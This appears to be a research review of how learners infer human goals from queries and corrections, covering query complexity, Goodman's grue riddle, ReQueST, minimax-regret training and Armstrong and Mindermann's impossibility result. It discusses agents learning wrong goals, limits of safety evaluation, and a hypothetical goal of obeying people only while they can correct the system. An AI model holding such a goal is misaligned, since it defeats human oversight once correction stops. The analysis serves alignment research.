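Choosing questions is more worthwhile when answers are unreliable. Hanneke and Yang also study noise that makes answers nearly random in only a limited share of cases. Under this noise, a learner that chooses its questions always does better than one that takes random cases, even with an infinite star number, because it can stop asking about the cases where answers are nearly random. But choosing reduces only the extra questions that the noise requires, and the total still grows at least as fast as 1/ε.

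A learner might also escape the bound by making up cases that aren't in the pool. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, show that this sometimes helps a great deal, as when the rule divides a plane with a straight line. If all the cases in the pool lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a learner limited to the pool may have to check them one at a time. Made-up cases elsewhere in the plane reveal which way the line runs, and the number of questions falls to the order of log(1/ε). Making up cases doesn't help with the quiet period, because asking about a moment outside a short period doesn't reveal where the period lies.

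Wang and Dughmi also construct a set of rules in which two well-chosen questions can confirm any given candidate, but finding the right one takes a number of questions that grows as a power of 1/ε. A goal that takes few questions to confirm may therefore take many to find. There is still no complete account of when made-up questions let a learner find the right candidate with only a few. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that, for infinite sets of candidates, this happens exactly when some fixed number of questions can always halve what remains.

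### Asking about a case or proposing a rule

Every question so far has been about a single case, which makes it a membership query. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares membership queries with five other kinds. The most important of the five is the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a case that the rule gets wrong.

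Angluin illustrates the two kinds of query with a learner working out which poker hands beat which. The learner can ask whether a particular hand with a pair of twos beats one with a pair of jacks, and the teacher says no. Or it can propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could refute this with the same two hands, since the hand with the pair of twos fits the description but loses.

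For a goal with at most one exception, one proposal replaces 1,048,576 questions. The robot proposes "vacuum unless someone is asleep, with no exceptions", and the owner either agrees or names the exception. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) makes the same point about rules that accept exactly one string of n binary digits. A learner that may propose a rule accepting no strings needs only one counterexample, because the only possible counterexample is the string itself.

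The learner must be free to propose rules outside its own list. Angluin's 1988 paper proves that if every rule on the list accepts just one string and the learner may propose only those rules, it can need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, even if it can also ask about individual strings. In the proof, the teacher puts off choosing the string for as long as possible. The teacher answers "no" to every question about a string and rejects every proposed rule, giving that rule's own string as the counterexample. Each reply eliminates at most one candidate. The paper also describes a more elaborate set of N rules, the "double sunflower", for which a learner under the same restriction can still need N − 1 queries, even with all six kinds of query.

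A learner that may propose any rule can use a majority vote. In each situation, its proposal follows what most of the remaining candidates recommend. Any counterexample is then a case that at least half of the candidates get wrong, so each counterexample removes at least half of them. For the vacuuming candidates, 20 proposals are always enough. The teacher finds the mistake in each proposal, so the learner doesn't have to find a good question.

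Majority votes become impractical when the candidates are too numerous to list or their majority has no short description. Angluin's 1990 paper demonstrates the problem for finite automata, simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol and accept or reject it. Whatever automaton of reasonable size the learner proposes, an unhelpful teacher can find a counterexample that eliminates only a tiny fraction of the candidates. Asking only about single strings doesn't work either, because an automaton may accept just one string, like a password. But a learner that uses both kinds of query can identify any finite automaton efficiently. Counterexamples reveal mistakes the learner would not have found on its own, and it can then ask about single strings to find their cause.

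Shapiro's program-debugging system from the early 1980s, as Angluin describes it, combines a counterexample with questions. The programmer reports a wrong result, which serves as the counterexample. The system then traces back through the computation that produced it, asking whether particular intermediate statements are true, such as whether 3 is a member of the list [1, 2]. It uses the answers to find the faulty line.

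### Corrections as counterexamples

A human correction resembles a counterexample. The robot's behaviour amounts to a proposed rule, and an owner who switches off the vacuum cleaner has found a case that the rule gets wrong. According to *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, one example from inside the quiet period reduces the number of further questions from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), because the learner can then search for each end of the period separately. The paper's practical example is a hate speech filter. Randomly chosen messages may contain no hate speech, but an editor can search the web for examples or notice one that the filter has let through.

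Some corrections are more useful than others. If the robot treats the quiet period as ending at 7:01 when it really ends at 7:00, a correction for 7:01 shows little more than that the robot was wrong about that moment. The learner in that paper therefore requests a case that a whole group of candidates gets wrong.

Confirming a proposal is a much larger task than correcting one. To say truthfully that "vacuum unless someone is asleep" has no exceptions, the owner has to know the right answer in all 1,048,576 situations. Angluin accepts that experts may not be able to do this and suggests that the learner instead test its proposal on random cases, treating a long enough run without a mistake as a "yes". A proposal that is wrong at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting 299 random cases right. But if all situations are equally common, there is only about a 0.03% chance that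 one particular exception will be among them. A single proposal can replace a million questions only when the person already knows where the exception is, or can find it without checking the situations one by one.

The learner can also ask about groups of situations, for example "Are there any exceptions when a guest is in the house?" If the owner can answer reliably, each question halves the number of situations where an exception could be, and about 20 questions will find it. Angluin notes that questions about groups may be more reasonable than questions about single cases when the learner can't easily construct a realistic case. For instance, it may be hard to simulate an X-ray with exactly the right features, but easier to describe those features. However, to answer the first question, about guests, the owner still has to consider half a million situations at once.

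### Teachers who don't know the answer

Sometimes a person can't give a reliable answer even about a single case. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) describe an attempt by Lang and Baum to train a neural network on handwritten digits with made-up queries. The queries tended to be blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people answered them very inconsistently. Psychologists have found that, for concepts in general, a person rarely gives consistent answers about exactly where the boundary lies. This is a problem for active querying because the boundary is often where the remaining candidates disagree.

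Angluin and colleagues study a teacher who may answer "I don't know" in a limited number of cases. These may be the worst possible cases for the learner, and asking again gets the same reply. In one version of the problem, the learner's rule may be wrong only in cases the teacher declined to judge. A stricter version requires the rule to be right everywhere, but the teacher's counterexamples may then include those cases. The same sets of rules are efficiently learnable in both versions.

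The counterexamples make the stricter version possible. If the robot can only ask about single situations and the owner answers "I don't know" about one of them, the rival whose exception is that situation stays in the consistent set permanently. There may be situations that nobody can judge.

In a third version, which Frazier and colleagues introduced in 1994, the learner must also learn where the teacher is uncertain. The learner's final rule must reproduce the teacher's "yes", "no" or "I don't know" in every case. The teacher may not answer "I don't know" where its other answers already imply the answer.

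Angluin and colleagues also consider intended rules that combine a simple rule with a finite table of exceptions. For several kinds of simple rule, a learner can identify both parts with effort that grows polynomially with the size of the table. A robot can therefore find its owner's ten exceptions without checking a million situations. The learner again needs a teacher who supplies a counterexample whenever its current rule is wrong.

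### Three ways around the count

Few people would take the million rivals seriously, because each is the base goal with an arbitrary exception attached. A learner can also discount them by giving simpler goals more weight. If each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its weight, each rival has about a millionth of the base goal's weight, because picking out one situation from 1,048,576 takes 20 bits. But there are about a million rivals, so together they weigh as much as the base goal. If stating that there is an exception at all takes ten more bits, the base goal is favoured by 1,024 to 1 over all the rivals combined.

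Asking questions barely changes these odds, since half a million answers that agree with the base goal would only double them. The learner's confidence comes almost entirely from the weights it started with, so that confidence is justified only if people's goals are that simple in the learner's description language. A robot that has a feature for "someone is asleep" can describe that condition briefly, but a rule defining it in terms of camera pixels would be very long.

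*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) studies how many examples a teacher needs when it knows how the learner ranks the candidates. The learner picks the candidate it most prefers among those that fit the examples, so the teacher only has to rule out the candidates that the learner doesn't rank below the intended one. If the learner ranks the base goal first, teaching that goal takes no examples, and teaching any rival takes one, the exception itself. With a suitable ranking, six examples are enough to teach any rule that divides a space with a flat boundary, however many dimensions the space has.

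The teacher in this model knows the intended goal and shows the learner whatever example it needs. If an owner has an exception but never thinks to mention it, the robot is left with the base goal and will follow it confidently in the one situation where that goal is wrong. The learner in *Search Improves Label* depends on people in much the same way. It starts with simple rules and moves to more complex ones only when someone finds a case the simple ones get wrong.

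The second way to avoid asking one question per rival is to accept a small error rate. If all the vacuuming situations are equally common, a robot that follows the base goal without asking any questions makes a mistake at most about once in a million decisions. That is good enough if mistakes do little harm and the situations keep arising at the same rates. It may not be good enough if one of the twenty features is whether the room smells of gas, because a spark from the motor could ignite the gas.

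Rare failures also add up. A system that handles a billion requests would meet a one-in-a-million situation about a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict some language model failures before they happen by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolating from the most dangerous queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method relies on some test queries having a measurable chance of causing the failure. For a rival with a single exception, no query outside that exception has such a chance, because the rival behaves exactly like the base goal everywhere else.

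More varied tests don't remove the difficulty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that when harm is too rare relative to the number of independent trials, finding no harm isn't informative evidence of safety, however diverse the prompts. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help in the worst case either, so finding behaviour hidden in a fraction ε of inputs can still take about 1/ε tests.

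Finally, the learner can leave such rivals off its list, as happened when a quiet period had to last at least an hour. Decision stumps, rules that compare one measurement with a cutoff, are another example. According to *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025), their star number is twice the number of measurements, so 20 measurements give a star number of 40.

Some restrictions that look strict don't have this effect. Suppose the robot considers only rules that give each of its 20 features a weight and output "vacuum" when the weights of the features present add up to at least some cutoff. If every weight is 1 and the cutoff is 20, the rule outputs "vacuum" only when all 20 features are present, so it differs from "never vacuum" in a single situation. Changing the signs of some weights and adjusting the cutoff can single out any other situation in the same way, so the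 star number of this set of rules is still 1,048,576.

Weighted sums help much more when the learner can get richer answers than "yes" and "no". *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reverses the roles and lets a person test whether a robot has the right reward function. Brown and colleagues assume that the robot always maximises a reward function that is a weighted sum of features known to both sides. If the robot can report the reward of a state as a number, the person can work out 20 weights from 20 well-chosen states. If the person can build the test environments, watching the robot in two of them can verify its alignment across an infinite family of environments. Both results depend on the assumption about the reward function, which lets the person infer from what the robot does in one place what it would do in another. Brown and colleagues note that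 if the person can only ask which action the robot would take, exact verification is impossible, and even high confidence may require several questions in every state.

A restricted list of candidate goals may leave out an exception that the owner has. If the owner corrects the robot in a situation where that exception applies, the correction may contradict every remaining candidate, which at least reveals that the list was wrong. Without that correction, the robot can narrow its list to one goal and conclude that it has finished.

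## The case that ambiguity moves to situations nobody asks about

A robot that has narrowed its list to one goal knows what to do in every situation the list describes. Sceptics about querying doubt that this is enough. Their argument has three premises:

- Every query and every correction concerns some situation, or some range of situations.
- Two goals can agree in all of those situations and still recommend different actions elsewhere.
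- A capable system will sooner or later reach situations outside the query distribution.

On this view, querying and correction only move the ambiguity to situations nobody has asked about. The goals that still fit the human's answers and corrections agree on every situation someone has asked about. Their remaining disagreements are all about other situations, and the system will one day have to act in those.

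The extreme case is a learner that rules nothing out in advance. Suppose a household robot distinguishes ten situations and treats every way of assigning "vacuum" or "don't vacuum" to them as a possible goal. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidates. Each answer about a new situation removes half of the remaining candidates. After nine answers, two candidates are left, and they disagree about the tenth situation. The robot has eliminated 99.8% of the candidates but has learned nothing about that situation. With a million situations, it could ask a thousand questions that each halve the candidates and still have to guess in any situation it hadn't asked about.

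Real learners are less open-minded than the argument assumes, and people can give general answers. An owner who tells a robot to "keep off the rugs" has given an answer about every rug. But the robot must still decide whether a bath mat or a loose square of carpet counts as a rug. A general answer settles only the cases where the owner and the robot apply its words in the same way.

Whether two goals can agree on every question the learner asks and still differ elsewhere depends on which goals the learner considers. The theorems on identifying goals avoid this problem by assuming a fixed list of states, which each new environment only rearranges, but the sceptics worry about states that are not on the list.

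The premise that capable systems will encounter unusual situations is a prediction, and it is more plausible for some systems than for others. A thermostat does one job in one place, so it rarely encounters them. A system that does many kinds of work, or searches widely for the most effective plan, is much more likely to, partly because its own actions create new situations.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

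The argument's philosophical source is Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces the riddle by comparing two inferences. Observing that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but observing that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is. Both inferences have the same form, so something other than form must separate good generalisations from bad ones.

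Suppose every emerald examined so far is green, and let t be some future time. Goodman defines "grue" to apply to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue. The observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these claims predict different colours for the first emerald examined after t.

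Goodman argues that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which words need a time in their definitions depends on the language we start from. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", which mentions a time.

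We can build a rival goal in the same way. "Keep off the rugs until Friday, then ignore them" fits everything a robot's owner says or does before Friday. A question on Saturday eliminates it, but not the version that changes on Sunday, and some version always changes after the last question. These dates are arbitrary, but "do what people want for as long as they can correct you" is a more plausible rival of the same kind. Corrections cannot separate it from the intended goal, because every correction comes at a time when somebody is able to correct the system.

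In 1982, Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle about following rules. All the sums a person has ever done fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule that gives different answers for numbers larger than any the person has added.

### Extending human labels one case at a time

Sceptics deny that a machine can safely extend human judgements to situations nobody has judged. According to a further argument, an implausible consequence would follow if they were wrong.

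Imagine a robot surgeon that operates on dogs. People look at the surgical plans they can understand and say whether the dog would be healthy afterwards. For harder plans, the robot can inspect a model that predicts the result of each operation, so it doesn't lack facts about dogs. Suppose the robot is also guaranteed never to answer "healthy" when the right answer is "not healthy", although it may make the opposite mistake. Suppose, too, that given any set of correctly labelled cases, it is guaranteed to find at least one case outside the set that should be labelled "healthy".

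A machine that offers both guarantees can use them repeatedly, which makes them stronger than they sound. It adds the new case to the labelled set, which still contains no errors, and starts again. If the number of cases is finite and the guarantees hold at every stage, the machine stops only when it has found every healthy case. It has then used a few easy labels to determine which of all possible operations are healthy, including those that nobody yet understands.

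One such operation would turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the last molecule. Suppose that neither the surgeons nor the owners know that many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms. The dog looks well after the operation, and its organs work. But its body now needs the opposite forms from those in ordinary food. No food on Earth can sustain it, so it starves. An examination after its death finds nothing wrong with its organs.

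To answer correctly, the machine would have to treat mirror-imaging a dog as a change that matters, but not turning the dog to face the other way, even if no labelled dog ever faced in exactly that direction. A rule of rejecting all mirror images wouldn't work, because a mirror-imaged diamond is as good as the original. Which changes matter depends on what people want from a dog or a diamond. But the labels contained only answers to factual questions about easy cases, so it is unclear where the machine would have got information about people's values.

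It does not help if the machine stops before it reaches such strange cases. To know when to stop, it must recognise the changes that would make people rethink what they mean by "healthy", and this too depends on what they care about. The proposed conclusion is that no machine can offer both guarantees from a limited set of easy labels. This argument has no formal proof and faces several objections.

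One objection is that the argument seems to rule out ordinary learning. Someone who labels pictures of cats and dogs might always have had a slightly different distinction in mind, yet classifiers trained on such labels work well. The reply is that ordinary learning doesn't guarantee that a classifier will never give a wrong "yes", and a classifier can be useful even if it mislabels some unusual cats.

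Relaxing the guarantee also makes repetition much less powerful. If each new label has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that the first hundred are all right is only about 37%. Designers could train several versions of the machine and accept only the labels that the versions agree on. That works if the versions make independent mistakes, but versions trained on the same labels may well make the same ones.

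Finding one more case each time doesn't guarantee reaching every case, either. If there are infinitely many cases, the machine could keep finding slightly different versions of one routine operation forever and never get to mirror images. Even a finite number can be too large. With 500 yes-or-no features, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ cases, which the machine couldn't work through one by one in the lifetime of the universe.

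A deeper objection is that repetition adds no evidence. The machine derives each new label from the original labels and its own assumptions, so these already imply whatever it concludes in the hundredth round. Defenders of the argument accept this, but reply that the rounds might help work out what the original labels imply. This reply leaves open how much those labels imply.

Two groups of people might label every easy case identically but disagree about one hard case. A machine that has only the easy-case labels can't tell which group it is working for. If it must never wrongly answer "healthy", it has to withhold that answer on the hard case from both groups. It can give the answer only if its assumptions exclude one of the groups from the start. This version of the argument that ambiguity moves to situations nobody asks about is much harder to dispute.

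However, it may be enough for the machine to answer "unclear" in ambiguous cases, if a planner then chooses only plans that get a clear "yes". For example, a planner that has to keep a diamond safe can leave it in one piece, so nobody needs to decide whether a diamond taken apart atom by atom and rebuilt is still the same one.

Unclear cases are hard to recognise. The mirrored dog, for example, seemed perfectly clear to its owners. A machine could answer "unclear" whenever a case differs from the labelled ones, but every new case differs in some way. Suppose the organisers of a paragliding event have dealt only with pilots who were both licensed and experienced, or neither. A machine could answer "unclear" for an experienced pilot without a licence, because that combination is new. But if all the unlicensed pilots so far were called John, Sarah or Kelly, then an unlicensed pilot called Ahmed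 is also a new combination. The machine can treat experience as relevant and names as irrelevant only if it already has some information about what the organisers care about.

### Whether shared concepts do the narrowing

People face the same ambiguity when they learn from one another, and they usually work out what is meant. A child who has heard a few dogs called "dog" soon applies the word to dogs in general, without wondering whether it means "dog until next Friday". According to this reply to the sceptics, a learner that shares its teachers' concepts can generalise from a few examples because it never seriously considers most of the rival hypotheses.

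Goodman's own solution was of this kind. People have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", which makes "green" better entrenched. If two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with better entrenched terms overrides the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an account of how people actually choose their terms, without any ultimate justification of the choice. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that Goodman's solution has received surprisingly little attention. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that it fails to solve the riddle.

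Once the set of possible concepts is fixed, a few examples can greatly narrow down a word's meaning. Suppose a child hears a new word three times, each time for a Dalmatian, and considers only two meanings, "dog" and "Dalmatian". The speaker picks examples at random from whatever the word covers, and one dog in fifty is a Dalmatian. Three Dalmatians in a row have a one in 125,000 chance if the word means "dog" and are certain if it means "Dalmatian", so the examples shift the odds by 125,000 to 1 in favour of the narrower meaning. They don't shift the odds between "Dalmatian" and "Dalmatian until next Friday", so the child has to reject the second without evidence.

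A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may well pick up the same entrenched terms as people, and researchers can test whether this helps it choose good questions. At the least, it makes grue-like goals a weak reason to doubt that such a model can learn what someone wants.

Shared concepts help less when people have to revise the concepts themselves. The unlicensed expert at the paragliding event might have come from a country with different licensing rules. The organisers didn't design their distinction between licensed and unlicensed pilots for this case. They could extend it in more than one sensible way, and their choice would depend on whether they cared more about safety or the law. A learner with a perfect copy of their concepts from that morning could not have predicted their choice without also knowing their purposes.

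Sharing the owners' concept of health would mislead the machine about the mirrored dog, since the dog is healthy by that concept. The shared-concepts reply is convincing for everyday situations and for artificial rivals such as "grue", but it is much weaker for situations so new that people would change their minds about what their own words should cover.

### Asking about situations that have not happened

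A learner can ask about a strange situation before it arises. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit people on its track unless the driver diverts it to another. One candidate goal is to harm as few people as possible, and another is never to divert the train towards anyone. The two goals agree when either track is empty or when fewer people are on the current track than on the other, so labels from such cases can't distinguish them, however many the learner collects. The goals disagree when the current track has more people than the other but the other has at least one, and the learner can ask about that case without any real train being involved.

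Their method, ReQueST, starts with a generative model, which produces possible situations and predicts where actions lead. The learner uses this model to compose short clips of imagined behaviour, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels. The learner looks for four kinds of clip:

- behaviour on which the networks disagree most
- behaviour that they rate highest, in case the rating is a mistake
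- behaviour that they rate lowest, to collect examples of danger
- behaviour that least resembles anything the user has already labelled

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal area on a map and avoid a trap. In training it started in a corner far from the trap, but in deployment it started in the opposite corner, close to the trap. Learners whose queries covered only behaviour in the training environment learned to recognise none of the unsafe positions, and the agents they produced failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap.

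The clips also exposed a mistake before deployment. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, so the networks predicted that going further in that direction would be even better. The clips they rated highest therefore ended in the far corner, beyond the goal, and the user labelled them neutral.

The users in these experiments were programs that knew the true reward function. In the navigation test, the advantage of imagined clips depended on changing the starting corner. When the agent was tested from the corner where it had trained, queries about real behaviour worked as well or better. But in a car racing game, imagined clips did better even though the situation stayed the same, because the queries about real driving were too alike and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

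A learner can also build an unfamiliar situation and watch what the person does in it. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), a learner rearranges the obstacles in a maze with three goal squares and lava. A person who wants to reach any goal quickly always heads for the nearest one, so repeated demonstrations in one maze never reveal the other two.

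Their learner samples reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far. For each possible maze, it finds the behaviour that does best on average across the sample, then measures how far this behaviour falls short of the best one under each sampled reward function. It requests the next demonstrations in the maze with the largest average shortfall. Unlike a rule that picks the most uncertain maze, this one ignores uncertainty that would never affect what the agent should do, and it avoids unsolvable mazes, where no behaviour does better than any other. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. Learners that used a single maze or three random ones missed at least one goal.

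Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested an approximate version on harder tasks, including simulated bodies that hop, run or swim. The learners received 50 demonstrations in all, and the researchers then tested them in ten environments where nobody had given a demonstration. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Learner chose the environments | Random environments | One environment |
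|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing the environments helped in two tasks. In the other two, the difference between chosen and random environments was small compared with the variation between runs. In Swimmer, a program that just copied the expert's movements scored 130, so learning the reward didn't help there.

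In the accompanying theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the average shortfall is zero even in the worst environment of the available set, the learner's average estimate of the reward leads to the best behaviour in every environment of that set. The guarantee does not extend to environments outside the set, a limit that matters to the sceptics.

### Training on the situations where the agent does worst

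The same idea can guide an agent's training if a program searches for situations that expose a wrong goal. An agent's regret in a level is the gap between its score and the best possible score there. Standard training aims for a high average score, while minimax-regret training tries to minimize the agent's largest regret.

A mouse may learn to run to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually lies. If the cheese is elsewhere in only one level out of a thousand, ignoring it barely lowers the mouse's average score, but the mouse's regret in that level may be close to the maximum. An adversary, a program that picks levels to maximise the mouse's regret, would keep choosing such levels until the mouse learned to go to the cheese. It has to maximise regret rather than look for low scores, because an adversary that looked for low scores could fill the training with unsolvable mazes.

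Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works under ideal conditions. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent trained to within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, and so in any mixture of levels it meets in deployment. It therefore can't pursue a rival goal in a way that seriously harms its performance on the intended one. If the agent can see only part of the level, the limit must also include the regret that no policy could avoid.

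They tested the idea in three types of maze:

- The cheese usually lies in the top left corner, and the rival goal is to reach the corner.
- The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the rival goal is to reach the dish.
- The mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so every key is useful. The test levels have ten keys and three chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting them.

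Standard training produced the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish mazes, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with two adversaries. One stores the levels where the agent's regret seems highest and replays them. The other also makes small random changes to them. In the corner mazes, both adversaries kept the agent from learning the wrong goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When given exact figures for the best possible score, the adversary that changed levels succeeded in all three types of maze at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

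Those exact figures came from a program that solved each maze, which is feasible only in simple environments. In other environments, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score, for example from the agent's highest score in that level so far. When the adversary that changed levels used this estimate in the chest mazes, its agents did worse than those with standard training. The agents seldom scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of how much better they could have done was too low.

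Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their new estimate, combined with a new way of generating levels, consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve performance in unfamiliar levels generally, not to protect against wrong goals in particular.

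*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret cannot be calculated in complex environments because that requires the optimal policy, so it selects levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This method could be poor at exposing a wrong goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner would almost never find cheese elsewhere, so the levels that would reveal its mistake might be passed over as too hard.

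Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax-regret training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare, revealing situations. This partly answers the sceptics' prediction about capable systems, since the ability that takes a system into unfamiliar situations could also help its designers find those situations first.

However, the method assumes that the reward function is correct in the levels the adversary finds. That is easy to ensure in a maze, where a program can award a point for reaching the cheese wherever it is. In practice, the designers may have written the reward with ordinary cases in mind and got the rare ones wrong, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. Minimax-regret training would then thoroughly teach the agent the designers' mistake. The method can teach an agent a correctly specified goal,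 but it can't reveal what people want in situations they have never considered.

### Where imagined questions stop

An imagined question helps only if the learner generates the right case. ReQueST's tests made this fairly easy. In a test with handwritten digits, the baseline learner could ask only about 5 to 9 and then had to recognise 0 to 4. ReQueST's generative model had trained on images of all ten digits, so it could already produce the missing ones. In the navigation test, the researchers supplied the rule for how the agent moves and let the learner ask about any point on the map. This included the trap, which an agent exploring from the training corner would rarely visit.

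The mouse experiments show the same dependence. People decided which random changes the adversary could make to the levels. When no training level distinguished the two goals, the adversary succeeded only if those changes could create one that did, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner.

Searching for disagreement misses mistakes that all four networks share. ReQueST also looks for clips unlike those already labelled, which could expose some of these mistakes, but in the digit test the clips tended to be grainy images of the same few digits. After enough queries, the learner did better without such clips.

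The person also has to understand the situation they are asked to judge. In the car racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that clips were incomprehensible when the learner could compose them freely. They had to start each clip from a real scene and keep it close to what was likely under the generative model. This made the clips easier to judge but kept them near situations the learner had already encountered, where the sceptics see the least need for questions. Reddy and colleagues add that people may be unable to judge behaviour at all in long, complicated tasks, such as running a public transit system or planning a course of drug treatment, and suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help people evaluate such behaviour.

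Imagining the mirrored dog would not be enough for the learner to get the right label. If the robot surgeon showed the owners a clip of the dog just after the operation, they would label it healthy. Even owners who knew no chemistry would correctly label a longer clip in which the dog eats normally and wastes away. But the learner would have to predict the starvation and make the clip long enough to show it. In the racing game, each clip lasted 50 steps, while a race could last 1,000.

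## The case that human answers fit more than one goal

Even if a person answered a question about every situation a learner will ever encounter, the answers might not determine what the person wants. Each answer depends on the person's values, their beliefs about the situation and how they reason, and several combinations of these can produce the same set of answers.

### Three explanations of one answer

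A household robot asks its owner every evening whether to bring cake or fruit, and the owner says "cake". Several explanations fit this answer. The most obvious is that the owner prefers cake and asks for it. The owner might also prefer fruit but always choose against their own interest, or not care what they eat and say "cake" out of habit.

Watching someone in more environments cannot remove this kind of ambiguity, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, describes what the person values. A planner, p, turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is what the person would do in every state, then a planner and a reward function fit the person when p(R) = π. Three such pairs fit any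 behaviour whatever:

| What the person values | How the person chooses | What a helpful robot should bring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for whatever they in fact choose, 0 for anything else | Takes the option with the most points | Cake |
| −1 point for whatever they in fact choose, 0 for anything else | Takes the option with the fewest points | Fruit |
| Nothing | Follows habits that ignore the points | Either |

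Follow-up questions don't help, because answers are also behaviour. If the robot asks "Do you really want cake?", the contrary owner says yes, since that reply gets them the wrong food. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, the learner already knows the human's policy π exactly, so it could learn nothing new from further questions.

Their first theorem is more general. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore its reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

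The robot needs to know which explanation is right because it has to choose between bringing cake and bringing fruit. If it only had to predict its owner, the difference would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post on the same problem, points out that when two theories make exactly the same predictions, either can be used for prediction, and no data will ever change their relative probability.

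People often act against their own interests, so the same behavior can fit more than one goal. A robot's owner who eats cake every night and complains about their weight may value cake more than their health, or may value their health more but give in to temptation. These two kinds of owner could behave identically but want different things from the robot when it does the shopping.

### Why simplicity does not help

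A learner that gives simpler goals more weight can discount a million arbitrary exceptions to a vacuuming rule. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it couldn't dismiss the contrary owner in the same way, because the contrary owner is one of the simplest explanations available.

They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the owner's behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit the owner also reproduce this behaviour once a short extra step applies the planner to the reward function, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than a million bits. Each of the three pairs in the table adds only a few instructions to the behaviour program, so all three are close to the simplest explanation possible. The first, for example, adds "give a point to whatever this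 program does, then take the option with the most points".

The true explanation probably needs more bits, because it has to specify which of the owner's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. If that took another 1,000 bits, and each bit halved an explanation's weight, the learner would start with odds of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against the true explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. One of their examples is anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to give the size of this effect for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Individuals and cultures also differ in what they consider rational, so describing someone's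 behaviour doesn't settle which of their choices are irrational.

Even if the true explanation were as short as the others, simplicity couldn't distinguish it from its exact opposite. Reversing both the true planner and the true reward function describes a person who wants the opposite of what the owner wants and pursues it in the opposite way, so they behave just as the owner does. The reversal adds only two minus signs, which take a few bits to write. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, are short. Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but one that needed long code to reverse a sign would be odd.

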